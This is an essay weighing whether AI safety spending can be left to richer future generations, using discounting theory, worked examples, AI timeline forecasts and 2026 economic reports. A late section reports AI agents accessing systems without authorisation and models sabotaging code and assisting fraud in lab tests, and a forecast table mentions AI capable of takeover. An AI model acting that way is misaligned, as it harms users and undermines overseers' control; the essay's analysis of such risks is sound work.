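# Leaving AI safety to richer descendants: when the argument works and when it comes too late

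## The argument from richer descendants and the objection about timing

Economists and philosophers have argued for about a century over how much people alive now should give up for people who will live later. Much of the dispute depends on economic growth. If incomes keep rising, later people will be richer, and a sacrifice for them moves resources from the worse off to the better off. According to the richer-descendants argument, present people should not sacrifice for later people who will be much richer and better equipped.

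Artificial intelligence makes the case more extreme. In an AI growth boom, AI would raise economic growth far above the historical few percent a year, and people at the end of a long boom might be hundreds of times richer than people at its start. The same technology may bring serious dangers, so somebody has to decide whether to pay for a given protection now, out of comparatively small incomes, or leave the expense to later people who would barely notice it. The sequencing objection to waiting is that later wealth cannot pay for protection that had to be in place before the wealth existed.

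### The Ramsey rule

The usual tool for comparing present and future consumption goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, point out that the formula now attached to his name does not appear in that paper, though it expresses the attitude to saving that he set out there:

r = ρ + ηg

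- r is the discount rate on consumption: the yearly rate at which an extra dollar of consumption loses value as its date moves further into the future.
- ρ is pure time preference, a discount on wellbeing simply because it comes later (many authors write δ). Ramsey thought that ρ should ideally be zero, and called a positive value "ethically indefensible". Some economists who agree with him still allow a small ρ for the chance that nobody will be there to benefit. Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of climate economics, used 0.1% a year for this.
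- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.
- η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its worth as people get richer. Penn State's *Discount Rate*, a course page, introduces it as the answer to a question: a rich person gets less good from the next dollar than a poor person does, but how much less? If η is constant, an extra dollar to someone k times richer counts for 1/k^η as much. At η = 1, a person twice as rich gains half as much from it, and at η = 2 a quarter.

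The product ηg is called growth discounting. The term comes from *Climate Change and Future Generations* (2011), in which the legal scholars Revesz and Shahabian criticize writers on discounting for conflating separate justifications. Growth discounting does not depend on ρ, which represents caring less about people because they live later. It also differs from the opportunity-cost argument, which holds that a dollar spent on protection could have earned a return elsewhere.

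Suppose an AI boom makes consumption per person grow by 30% a year for 20 years. With continuous compounding, consumption per person rises by a factor of e^(0.30 × 20) = e^6, or about 400. If η = 1.5 and ρ = 0, the discount rate is 1.5 × 30% = 45% a year, and an extra dollar in 20 years is worth e^(−0.45 × 20) = e^(−9), or about 1/8,100 of a dollar now. A project that costs one dollar today is therefore worth doing only if it provides more than $8,100 to people 20 years from now.

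If growth were 2% a year and everything else stayed the same, people would be about 1.5 times as rich after 20 years, and the extra dollar would still count for about 55 cents. So nearly all of the effect comes from the assumed boom. The result is also very sensitive to η. With the boom, the fraction is about 1/400 at η = 1 and about 1/163,000 at η = 2. These fractions apply to one more dollar for people who are already rich, so they don't measure how bad it would be if a catastrophe prevented the wealth from appearing.

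### Two versions of the argument

According to the introduction to Parfit's *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), relying on a discount rate gives one reason to think that the present generation need not sacrifice for later ones. That conclusion rests on two different ideas, one about who ought to pay for a protection and one about who would provide it best.

On the fairness version of the argument, the poor should not subsidise the rich. The American economist Gordon Tullock was an early proponent. Brown (1985), in *The Fairness of Discounting*, reports that Tullock argued in 1964 that one need not worry about what discounting does to future generations, since they will be wealthier. Brown adds in a note that Tullock was making the modest point that people are unlikely to want to give up income to those who have more. Decades later, in *The Reality of Redistribution*, Tullock (1997)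 considered schemes that take money from today's poor to speed up growth. The future poor gain, but he thought the transfer more regressive because they will be better off than the people who paid. In the same chapter, however, he also asks by what moral authority a society reduces the incomes of future generations, who have no vote.

Dorf on Law's *Robin Hood Travels Through Time* (2016), a post on a legal blog, presents nearly the strongest form of the argument from richer descendants. By its figures, living standards would at least double and might more than quadruple between 2016 and 2091, so a Robin Hood who could move wealth through time would take from the people of 2091 and give to those of 2016. But a generation can improve the lives of later generations and not earlier ones, and Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that taxing the future to benefit the present is not technically possible.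 People today can still do less for the future, by investing less or by not paying for a protection.

*The Ramsey Rule*, a book chapter on discounting, argues that people who dislike inequality would still invest for wealthier descendants if the return were large enough to make up for the extra inequality. The return they would require depends on η, which also has implications for the present. Stern and Taylor made this point in 2007 against William Nordhaus, a climate economist who favoured a fairly high value. In their example, quoted by Beard and Kaczmarek, η = 3 means that a transfer from a wealthy person to someone with a fifth of the resources would be worth making even if over 99% of the money was lost on the way (5³ is 125, so less than a cent in the dollar has to arrive). Anyone who cites a high η as a reason to do little for the future should be prepared to accept what it implies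 about redistribution today.

Brown reached a related result by modelling a vote on how equally to spread income over time. The voters are the present generation, assumed to be the poorest, and all the generations after it. They share the same tastes, and a generation later than the present one casts the deciding vote. The majority favours discounting in every case of rising income only if the voters' taste for equality is strong. If it is weaker, the majority votes against discounting for some patterns of rising income. The fairness version of the argument therefore needs a real commitment to equality, because descendants being richer is not enough on its own.

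Another problem is that growth discounting uses averages. Derek Parfit objected in 1984 that some future people will be no better off than we are, or worse off, and that it is wrong to discount their wellbeing just because their contemporaries are doing well. Revesz and Shahabian make a similar point about climate policy, where the developed countries that would pay most of the cost are probably richer now than the beneficiaries in developing countries will be later. But Beard and Kaczmarek have a good answer to Parfit, which is that in a growing world it seems fair to expect the future rich to look after the future poor, since even today's billionaires may be less well off than many people to come.

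Their answer relies on the future rich being able to divert their riches to the task. That brings in the capability version: later people will do the job better and more cheaply, so the job should wait for them. An essay from the Hoover Institution puts this down to common sense, since future technologies for health, income and the environment will be much better than present ones. It cites 150 years of continuing technical advance, from which each later generation has benefited. (It also remarks that parents and governments have not responded by leaving their descendants less education or capital. They have left more, which sits awkwardly with the fairness version as an account of how people behave.)

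The capability version has held up fairly well where one resource can substitute for another. Fisher (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, cites evidence that technical progress had broadened the resource base enough to avert the scarcity Malthus predicted. But cheaper metals and better machines would not restore the Grand Canyon after someone built a hydroelectric project there, and the paper treats the loss of whole environments, including a clear-cut redwood forest, as a separate problem.

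In a modern variant of the argument, later people are also more willing to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call safety a luxury in *Existential Risk and Growth*, because as people get richer, giving up some consumption hurts less and the future they stand to lose is worth more. In their model, a well-run society accepts risky technologies while it is poor and spends heavily on safety once it is rich, so danger rises and later falls. This is probably the best formal support for deferral.

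### The sequencing objection, step by step

The objection can be set out in three premises and a conclusion.

1. The protection must work before date T.
2. The wealth arrives at T or later.
3. Nobody can repair the loss afterwards, however rich they are.
4. So the wealth cannot buy the protection.

Premises 1 and 2 together count against the capability version. Suppose that a dangerous AI system goes into use in year 10 and that the boom makes people rich by year 20. The engineers of year 20 may have far better methods for making such a system safe, at a hundredth of the price, but those methods can't help in year 10. The deadline for paying is even earlier than premise 2 suggests, because protections have a lead time, the delay between paying for a protection and having it work. A safeguard that takes four years to build must be funded by year 6.

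A defender of the capability version can reply that richer descendants could repair the damage after it happens. Premise 3 rules out this reply. Where the premise is false, the reply is a good one, and deferral may be the right choice even though the danger comes before people are richer.

The objection is weaker against the fairness version of the argument. Premises 1 and 2 imply that the future rich, whom Beard and Kaczmarek would have pay, will not yet have the money when it is needed. Premise 3 rules out letting the harm occur and compensating the victims. But a taxpayer on a modest wage who funds a safeguard in year 6 still gives up consumption that matters a good deal to her, partly for the sake of people who will be several hundred times richer. The objection does not answer her complaint that this is unfair; it shows only that waiting would not resolve it. It therefore supports keeping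 the sum no larger than necessary and raising it from the present rich.

A fast boom partly weakens the complaint. Twenty years is less than a generation, so many of the people who pay for the protection would also get rich, and for them paying is more like buying insurance than giving a gift.

Expected wealth can even be a reason to spend more on safety now. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, when people come to expect faster growth, the best policy becomes stricter immediately, before anyone is richer, because there is more to lose. The probability of survival in the model also depends on the total risk over time, including the period before the wealth arrives, and a richer society's later caution does not reduce that earlier risk.

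### Dangers and losses

Premise 3 is most plausible for two kinds of loss, existential catastrophe and lock-in. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Extinction would leave no descendants to become rich, and a lock-in may leave rich descendants who cannot or will not use their wealth to change things back.

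Premise 1 refers to a single date, but not every danger has one. Transition risk, also called step risk, is the danger incurred by moving to a new technology or condition, such as switching on a kind of AI system that nobody has run before. State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, as it would over decades of living with a widespread ability to engineer pathogens. Both are measured by the hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A steady hazard rate of 0.1% a year adds up to about a 2% chance of catastrophe over 20 years and nearly 10% over a century. Later wealth can still reduce whatever part of such a state risk lies ahead, but it cannot reduce the risk of a transition that is already over.

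### The questions in order

Each premise is a factual claim about a particular danger and a particular protection, and it may hold for one safeguard and fail for the next. Someone deciding whether to pay now has to ask:

1. What does the discount rate in the calculation measure? It may be right for extra consumption and wrong for survival.
2. When does the danger arrive, when does the wealth become available, and what is the protection's lead time? If the wealth comes early enough to pay for the protection and have it working in time, the sequencing objection fails and the case for waiting is open.
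3. Is the danger a transition risk, a state risk, or some of each?
4. If the worst happens, could richer people undo it?
5. What would waiting gain? The work may get cheaper or better. There may also be quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, when one of the options cannot be undone. It can favour delaying an expensive commitment, and equally delaying a dangerous technology.
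6. If some protection has to come first, how much is worth buying?
7. Who should bear the cost, and can borrowing or some other arrangement pass part of it to the people who will be rich?

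## What a growth-based discount rate does and does not measure

In the example of a 20-year boom, an extra dollar for people 400 times richer than we are counted for only 1/8,100 of a dollar now. That fraction applies only if the person who gets the dollar is alive and the dollar adds to what she already has. Protection against extinction makes it more likely that she will exist, and protection against lock-in makes it more likely that she will have some say over how she lives, which is different from adding to her income.

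The British government already exempts some benefits from growth discounting. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* splits the standard rate of 3.5% a year into time preference and a "wealth effect", which is another name for growth discounting. The *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* divides the rate further into 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk, and 2% for growth (η = 1, g = 2%). Health has its own rate of 1.5%, on the argument that the wealth effect is not relevant to it.

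At ordinary growth rates, discounting consumption and health at different rates makes a modest difference. After 20 years, a unit of consumption counts for about 50% of its present value and a unit of health for about 74%. But if officials used 30% growth in the same formula, consumption would count for about 1/545 of its present value, while health would stay at 74%. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued for a similar separation in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). If a benefit gets less weight because its recipients are rich, the weight should depend on how rich they are and what the benefit is, not on the date.

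### Small changes and large ones

Economists call a project marginal when it is too small to alter the economy's path. Standard cost-benefit analysis assumes that projects are marginal. *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects* (Dietz and Hepburn, 2013) shows how the analysis changes when they are not.

Suppose people will consume c at some later date, and a project changes that by Δ. If the utility function u converts consumption into wellbeing, the true gain is u(c + Δ) − u(c). Discounting uses u′(c) × Δ, the value of one extra dollar multiplied by the number of dollars. The two agree if Δ is small or if u is a straight line. The curvature of u, which η measures, is both the reason to discount for growth and the source of the error, so setting η = 0 removes both.

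Dietz and Hepburn put the overestimate at about 5% for a one-off gain of 10% of consumption, with η = 1. The straight-line method underestimates losses, and the error can become very large. If someone loses half her consumption, the method gives a loss of 0.50 units of utility, when the actual loss is 0.69. If she loses 99%, the figures are 0.99 and 4.6. The straight-line figure can never exceed 1, however close she comes to losing everything.

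Dietz and Hepburn then tried the method on DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. Their project held carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 420 parts per million from 2005 to 2205. They valued it first by comparing total wellbeing with and without the project, and then by discounting its costs and benefits along each of three fixed growth paths. One path was "utopian", meaning that emissions continued unchecked but climate change did no damage. Many earlier studies had taken their discount rates from this kind of path.

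With η = 1 and ρ = 1%, the project raised wellbeing, but discounting along the utopian path gave it a negative value. The margin was small, and Dietz and Hepburn warn against putting much confidence in small net benefits from such models. At η = 0.5, the sign was right, but the estimate was off by about $25 trillion, roughly 30% of the project's true value. For a dam in Laos that cost about 10% of national consumption to build, the sign could be wrong in either direction at high values of η, depending on which growth path was used to set the discount rate.

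In these cases people become richer or poorer, but with extinction, one of the two paths has nobody whose consumption could change. A cheap safeguard can therefore have a non-marginal benefit, even if it makes only small changes to consumption and risk. For example, it might cost 1% of one year's consumption and lower the chance of extinction by one in 20,000. The problem is pricing the loss itself as a quantity of missing consumption, rather than the small change in probability, which is easy to handle because expected utility is proportional to probability.

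### The branch in which the descendants exist

A forecast in which consumption grows by 30% a year and nothing goes wrong is a utopian path in Dietz and Hepburn's sense. It describes what happens if people survive the danger.

Let S be the probability that people survive, and V the value of everything that follows if they do, including their wealth. If we set the value of having no future at zero, the expected value of the future is S × V, and a protection that raises S by ΔS is worth ΔS × V. The forecast that descendants will be 400 times richer belongs in V, so it can only make the protection more valuable. Growth discounting would use the same forecast to lower the protection's value. It would also be circular, because it would assume that people survive when calculating whether their survival is worth paying for.

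Beard and Kaczmarek give a rule for which extinction risks belong in the discount rate. The rate may include a background risk that the decision can't affect, but a risk that depends on the decision has to count as a loss, at the full value of the wellbeing at stake. So the 1% for catastrophic risk in the British rate may be acceptable for a railway, since building one doesn't affect the chance of a catastrophe. But in the appraisal of a project meant to reduce that risk, including it in the rate would treat a larger danger as a reason to do less about it.

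For ordinary goods, a defender of growth discounting would be right to say that every forecast is conditional on something and that a small chance of extinction hardly matters. If there is a 1% chance that nobody will be around in 20 years, the expected value of a dollar delivered then falls by 1%, and the rest of the calculation does not change.

The answer works less well if the bad branch contains survivors. Say there is a 90% chance that the boom makes people 400 times richer and a 10% chance that it ends in a collapse, leaving people with a third of what we consume. With η = 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about 5.2 times as much to those survivors as it is to us (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2). A dollar that reaches people in either case is worth about 52 cents now, even with the same η and ρ = 0 that gave 1/8,100 before, and nearly all of the 52 cents comes from the collapse. This result depends heavily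 on the 10%, which is an invented number, but even a 1% chance of the same collapse would give about 5 cents, still hundreds of times more than the original figure.

Jones (2023) argues in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI would raise living standards most under the same conditions that seem most likely to bring existential risk. If he is right, anyone who raises their growth forecast should usually raise their estimate of the danger too. A discount rate based only on the growth forecast would include the higher growth but leave out the greater danger.

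### A worked example

To compare a present sacrifice with a chance of survival, one needs a scale on which both appear. Jones and Trammell and Aschenbrenner both set the utility of being dead at zero. In the second model, consumption of 1 means the level at which life is just worth living, and for η other than 1 the utility of a year at consumption c is:

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

The illustrative numbers below use parameters from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, with η = 1.5, ρ = 0.02, and present consumption of about 9.

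1. With η = 1.5 the formula becomes u(c) = 2 × (1 − 1/√c). At c = 9, a year of life has a utility of 2 × (1 − 1/3), or about 1.33.
2. As c increases, 1/√c shrinks towards zero, so the utility of a year can never exceed 2.
3. If consumption stays at 9 forever, the future is worth 1.33/0.02, or about 67. If limitless wealth arrived at once, it would be worth 2/0.02 = 100.
4. An extra unit of consumption at c = 9 adds c^(−1.5) = 1/27 to utility. Giving up 1% of one year's consumption means giving up 0.09 units, which costs about 0.0033.
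5. The sacrifice breaks even if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.0033/67, or about 5 in 100,000, with no further growth. With limitless wealth the threshold is 0.0033/100, or about 3.3 in 100,000.

The factor 1/8,100 does not enter this calculation. Expected wealth lowers the threshold for buying a safeguard by a third, so a safeguard worth buying without economic growth is also worth buying if rapid growth is coming.

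Suppose someone 400 times richer than we are loses a year of life. If an analyst did apply the growth discount factor, counting only her lost consumption and leaving out pure time preference, the loss would be equivalent to about 5% of one year's consumption today. On the utility scale, the year is worth nearly six years of our consumption, almost 120 times as much. The gap grows as she gets richer, because each dollar matters less to her while a year of her life matters no less.

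The thresholds depend heavily on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year of consumption. This ratio is 4 with the numbers above. Jones estimates it at about 6 for the United States, from a value of about $250,000 for a year of life and consumption of about $40,000 per person. With no further growth, the threshold for giving up 1% of a year's consumption is 0.01 × ρ divided by this ratio. The table changes one assumption at a time.

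| Assumption | Threshold with no further growth (per 100,000) | Threshold with limitless wealth at once (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| ρ = 0.5% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| ρ = 4% | 10 | 6.7 |
| A year of life is worth 6 years' consumption | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| η = 2, with the ratio still at 4 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| A further unavoidable extinction risk of 1% a year | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The example shows that the wealth of the people protected is not a reason to raise the threshold for a safeguard. To tell whether a particular safeguard meets its threshold, someone still has to estimate how much it reduces the danger, and an estimate of a few chances in 100,000 will usually be little better than a guess.

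Lock-in is harder to account for, since its victims would go on living and might be rich. But if it took away a quarter of the wellbeing of someone consuming 400 times as much as we do, the loss in this model would be as large as if her consumption alone had fallen by more than 99%. It is hard to judge whether a given regime would do that much harm, and we can't tell from her income.

### What still counts in favour of waiting

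Even if we don't discount the value of survival for growth, we still discount it at ρ. At ρ = 2%, a catastrophe 20 years from now counts for 67% as much as the same catastrophe today, and one a century away counts for about 14%. With no growth, the threshold of 5 in 100,000 would rise to 7.5 in 100,000 for the first and 37 in 100,000 for the second. Someone who sincerely holds a high ρ therefore has a reason to spend less on distant dangers, and arguments about marginal utility can't remove that reason.

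Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, notes broad agreement in moral philosophy that ρ should be zero, but defends a positive rate by arguing that a generation may be partial to the generations nearest to it. Beard and Kaczmarek report that he also accepts that the distance that ultimately matters is in the family tree. Such partiality gives little reason to neglect a danger 20 years away, because most of the victims would be ourselves and our children.

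A more restrictive view holds that benefits to people who don't yet exist don't matter at all. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that someone who held the strictest form of this view should discount at the rate at which people now alive die, about 0.8% a year. Adding that to the 2% in the example raises the threshold only from 5 to 7 in 100,000.

The bound on utility also limits what advocates of early protection can claim. In the example, limitless wealth makes the future worth only 50% more, and with η = 2 and the same value for a year of life, only 25% more. These increases are too small to show that the boom makes survival almost infinitely valuable, or that people today should give up nearly anything for it. A much larger increase would require an η of 1 or less, so that utility has no ceiling. But then, as Jones points out, infinite consumption would be worth any gamble short of certain extinction,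 which he finds unappealing.

The ceiling applies only to consumption, though, and a boom could bring other benefits. If medical advances halved the death rate in Jones's model from 1% to 0.5% a year, a future of limitless consumption would gain another third in value, because longer lives don't run into diminishing returns the way extra income does. A growing population can have a similar effect for someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing. These are reasons to value survival more, but they depend on what people think a good future contains and don't follow from the growth forecast alone.

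Growth discounting is the right tool for deciding who should pay for protection, because that question is about extra dollars for people who exist in either case. Giving up 1% of a year's consumption would reduce our wellbeing about 20 times as much as it would reduce the wellbeing of people 400 times richer. For a fixed sum of money, the ratio is about 8,000. If the same protection would work equally well whether people bought it now or later, this difference alone would be an overwhelming reason to wait. If people must buy it early, the example already includes the larger loss, because the 0.0033 is the wellbeing that people at our level of consumption lose from the sacrifice.

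Growth discounting also applies in full when the damage is a partial loss of consumption. Suppose a faulty AI system will destroy $1,000 worth of goods per person in 20 years, and everyone will be 400 times richer by then. With η = 1.5 and ρ = 0, preventing the loss is worth about 12 cents per person today. Spending $10 per person on a safeguard now would be a mistake, even if it were certain to work.

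The calculation changes if the damage grows with the economy. A fault that destroys 1% of all consumption destroys 400 times as much when people are 400 times richer, so a 1% loss in 20 years counts for about 1/20 of a 1% loss today, far more than 1/8,100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a related point about research that treats catastrophes as proportional cuts in consumption. In that research, getting richer does not change the fraction of their own consumption that people would give up to avoid such a cut, so wealth alone would not make later people more eager to buy safety.

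The case for waiting can hold even when the economic losses are very large. If people 400 times richer than we are lost 90% of their consumption, they would still be 40 times richer than us, and in the example their wellbeing would fall by less than 4%. The straight-line method understates that loss by a factor of almost five, but the loss is small, as the method implies. A financial crash in a very rich society might be like this if it killed nobody and left people able to govern themselves. If it also carried a chance of war or of a permanent seizure of power, an analyst would have to count that risk separately, based on the value of the lives and freedom at stake, and apply growth discounting only to the lost consumption.

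## Putting the danger, the safeguard and the wealth on one timeline

If nobody can repair a loss afterwards, the protection against it has to be working when the danger arrives. Let W be the date when the wealth becomes usable, L the lead time, and D the date of the danger. A protection that waits for the wealth starts working at W + L, so deferral can work only if

W + L < D

Nobody knows these dates, so in practice the test is how likely D is to come before W + L. Suppose the wealth is usable from the start of 2034, the lead time is 4 years, and the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2028 to the start of 2040. The protection then works from the start of 2038. Ten of the 12 years in which the danger might arrive fall before that, so the chance that the protection comes too late is 10/12, or about 83%.

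That figure assumes the danger arrives at some point. If there is only a 10% chance that it ever will, there is about an 8% chance that waiting leaves people facing it unprotected.

The 83% also overstates the harm from waiting, because a protection bought now might be late too. If people start one at the beginning of 2027, it works from 2031 and has a 25% chance of being too late. It is in time in 75% of cases, against 17% for the deferred protection, which would have to be 4.5 times as effective to prevent as much harm. If today's version would stop more than about 22% of the catastrophes it was in time for, even a perfect version bought in 2034 would prevent less harm.

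| Change to the example | Deferred protection works from | Chance that it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2038 | 83% |
| Lead time of 1 year | 2035 | 58% |
| Lead time of 8 years | 2042 | 100% |
| Wealth usable in 2028 | 2032 | 33% |
| Danger equally likely from 2035 to 2055 | 2038 | 15% |

### When the wealth becomes usable

Wealth is usable once someone willing to pay for the protection can spend it. National income, company revenue, share values and public budgets can become usable many years apart.

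The US economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That is fast for a rich country, but it isn't an AI growth boom. At that rate, the economy would take more than 16 years to double and about 140 years to grow 400-fold, compared with 20 years in the boom example.

AI already shows up in GDP, mostly as spending on equipment. In the government's first estimate for the third quarter, investment in information processing equipment rose 37.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). A new data centre adds to GDP while companies are building and equipping it, before anyone knows whether it will make people richer. Meanwhile, those companies compete with other buyers for chips, electricity and copper. *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic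 impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that many officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, blame data centre construction for faster price rises.

Productivity is a better sign of lasting wealth. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and by 2.1% over the year, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI has had little effect on overall productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most of the analysis was done in June, so it could have missed a later effect, though a single quarter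 of fast growth is weak evidence that there was one.

Most workers had not become noticeably richer. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year, and labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947.

Company revenue has grown much faster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that rate, the two companies would together take in about $108 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world GDP, though this total is rough because they count revenue differently.

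Revenue isn't spare money either. In the same quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion and Anthropic had one of $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Growth is also uneven. In early December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had not changed in two months.

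**Valuations.** Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November. A valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and it can't be used to pay engineers until someone sells shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares. Its seven founders held shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares eventually. That would be about $120 billion if they keep the pledges and the price holds. It may not hold, since some investors cut their estimate of the company's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in the weeks before the listing, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

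**Public budgets** will probably benefit later than the companies do. A government gets little from a boom until people and companies have earned income and paid tax on it, and the legislature must then vote to spend the money on protection. Revenue grows more slowly where taxes fall mainly on wages and labour's share of income is falling. The United States also generally taxes gains on shares only when the owners sell. A government could borrow sooner, but the early boom makes borrowing more expensive. Surging investment in data centres is putting upward pressure on interest rates, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), though weaker investment in housing has offset this for now.

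Officials disagree about how quickly national income will follow. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI could keep growth well above its long-run average. In a speech reported in Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*, the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said he expects new technology to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", and he called the timing uncertain. If a protection needs taxpayers to be much richer, dating it to the 2030s therefore assumes a boom that hasn't begun.

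### When the danger might arrive

Most forecasts give dates for what AI systems will be able to do, and they use different definitions. The philosopher Ord collects several of these forecasts in *Broad Timelines* and adds his own.

| Forecaster | What the date refers to | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | AI comparable to a new country populated by highly intelligent people | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
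| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a human does | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
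| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

These forecasts give dates for AI capabilities, which are only a rough substitute for the date of the danger. The danger could come later or not at all, since a system that could take over the world might have no tendency to do so, and people might use expert-level AI safely for decades. It could also come earlier, if a less capable system helped someone build a biological weapon.

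Ord breaks down Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, giving a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after, for a total of 76% by January 2037. With that substitution, a safeguard that starts working in 2038 would have at least a 76% chance of being too late. The chance is about 50% on Ord's own forecast and below 50% with Erdil's median.

Fast forecasts also weaken the case for slow protections that people pay for today. A safeguard that was started in 2027 and took four years to put in place would be too late about half the time on Kokotajlo's forecast, and almost always on Amodei's. Someone who finds those forecasts convincing should favour protections that work within months over ones that take years, whoever pays for them.

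Ord's main argument is that nobody should rely on a single date. Well-informed people disagree, most of them are very uncertain themselves, and they change their minds. Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later since 2023 and Erdil's earlier, while the average on the forecasting site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. Ord compares an official who plans around the most convenient credible date to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events are very close, when there would be time only for crude responses.

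His definition also puts the ability to take over the world at about the time when technological progress doubles in speed. If growth in income per person doubled too, from 2% a year to 4%, people would be about 48% richer after ten years, instead of 22%. In that case, the danger can begin when the boom begins, and the wealth accumulates afterwards.

### How long a protection takes

The lead time includes hiring, negotiation, testing and adoption. A treaty or law usually takes many years. In 1961, the UN General Assembly called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force in 2024, with many of its duties applying only later.

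New institutions can form faster after a shock. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the group that became the European Union would all form in under eight months. In reality this took between six and seven years, after a world war had created the will to do it.

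Expertise also takes time to build. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, a term Ord didn't understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. A government with ten times as much money in 2016 could have funded more posts, but it could not have filled them with experienced people because there were none yet.

Some steps keep their normal speed even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first COVID vaccine authorised in the United States. The key advisory meeting took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

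These fixed delays matter more if AI speeds up everything around them. Suppose that, at the ordinary pace of technology, a danger would arrive 20 years after the wealth, and that the law protecting against it takes 4 years to put in place. Waiting for the wealth before starting on the law would be fine. If AI makes technology advance ten times as fast, the gap shrinks to 2 years while the law still takes 4, so the danger arrives 2 years before the law is ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that accelerating technology is like slowing down whatever doesn't accelerate with it, including human thought and political timetables.

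A government could cheaply shorten the lead time by drafting the law, training the inspectors and agreeing on the tests now, then leaving the expensive part until it is richer. Cutting the lead time by three years improves the odds exactly as much as having the wealth three years sooner. If a plan to defer would deliver the safeguard too late because of its lead time, this preparation may be enough to deliver it in time.

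### What came first in 2026

During 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, accessed external systems without authorisation, and laboratories paused training. Anthropic listed this kind of behaviour first among the 88 risk factors in its share sale prospectus. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company told investors that its models have behaved in unintended ways, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed". Cyprus Mail reports that models have also sabotaged computer code and assisted with fraud in Anthropic's own controlled tests.

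Serious failures of control came before broad prosperity, while real pay was growing by about 1% a year. This order fits the sequencing objection, but the evidence is limited because none of the failures was catastrophic and developers could still stop their own systems. A fault that lets an agent into the wrong computer may be weak evidence of when an AI system could do permanent damage.

A defender of deferral could even find the year reassuring. Small failures give warning while the stakes are fairly low, and a pause is a protection with almost no lead time, so a developer need not buy it years ahead. But a pause only delays the danger unless someone uses the time to build a safeguard. It also depends on what rivals do. In Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow the pace of development on its own. (Proposals for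 a coordinated slowdown raise separate questions about cost.)

### If the wealth and the danger arrive together

The worked example treats the dates of the danger and the wealth as independent. This is unrealistic, since both would come from the same technology. If AI progress stalls, neither arrives, and if it speeds up, both come early. A defender of deferral can object that anyone who fears a danger in 2030 should not assume that the wealth will come only in 2034.

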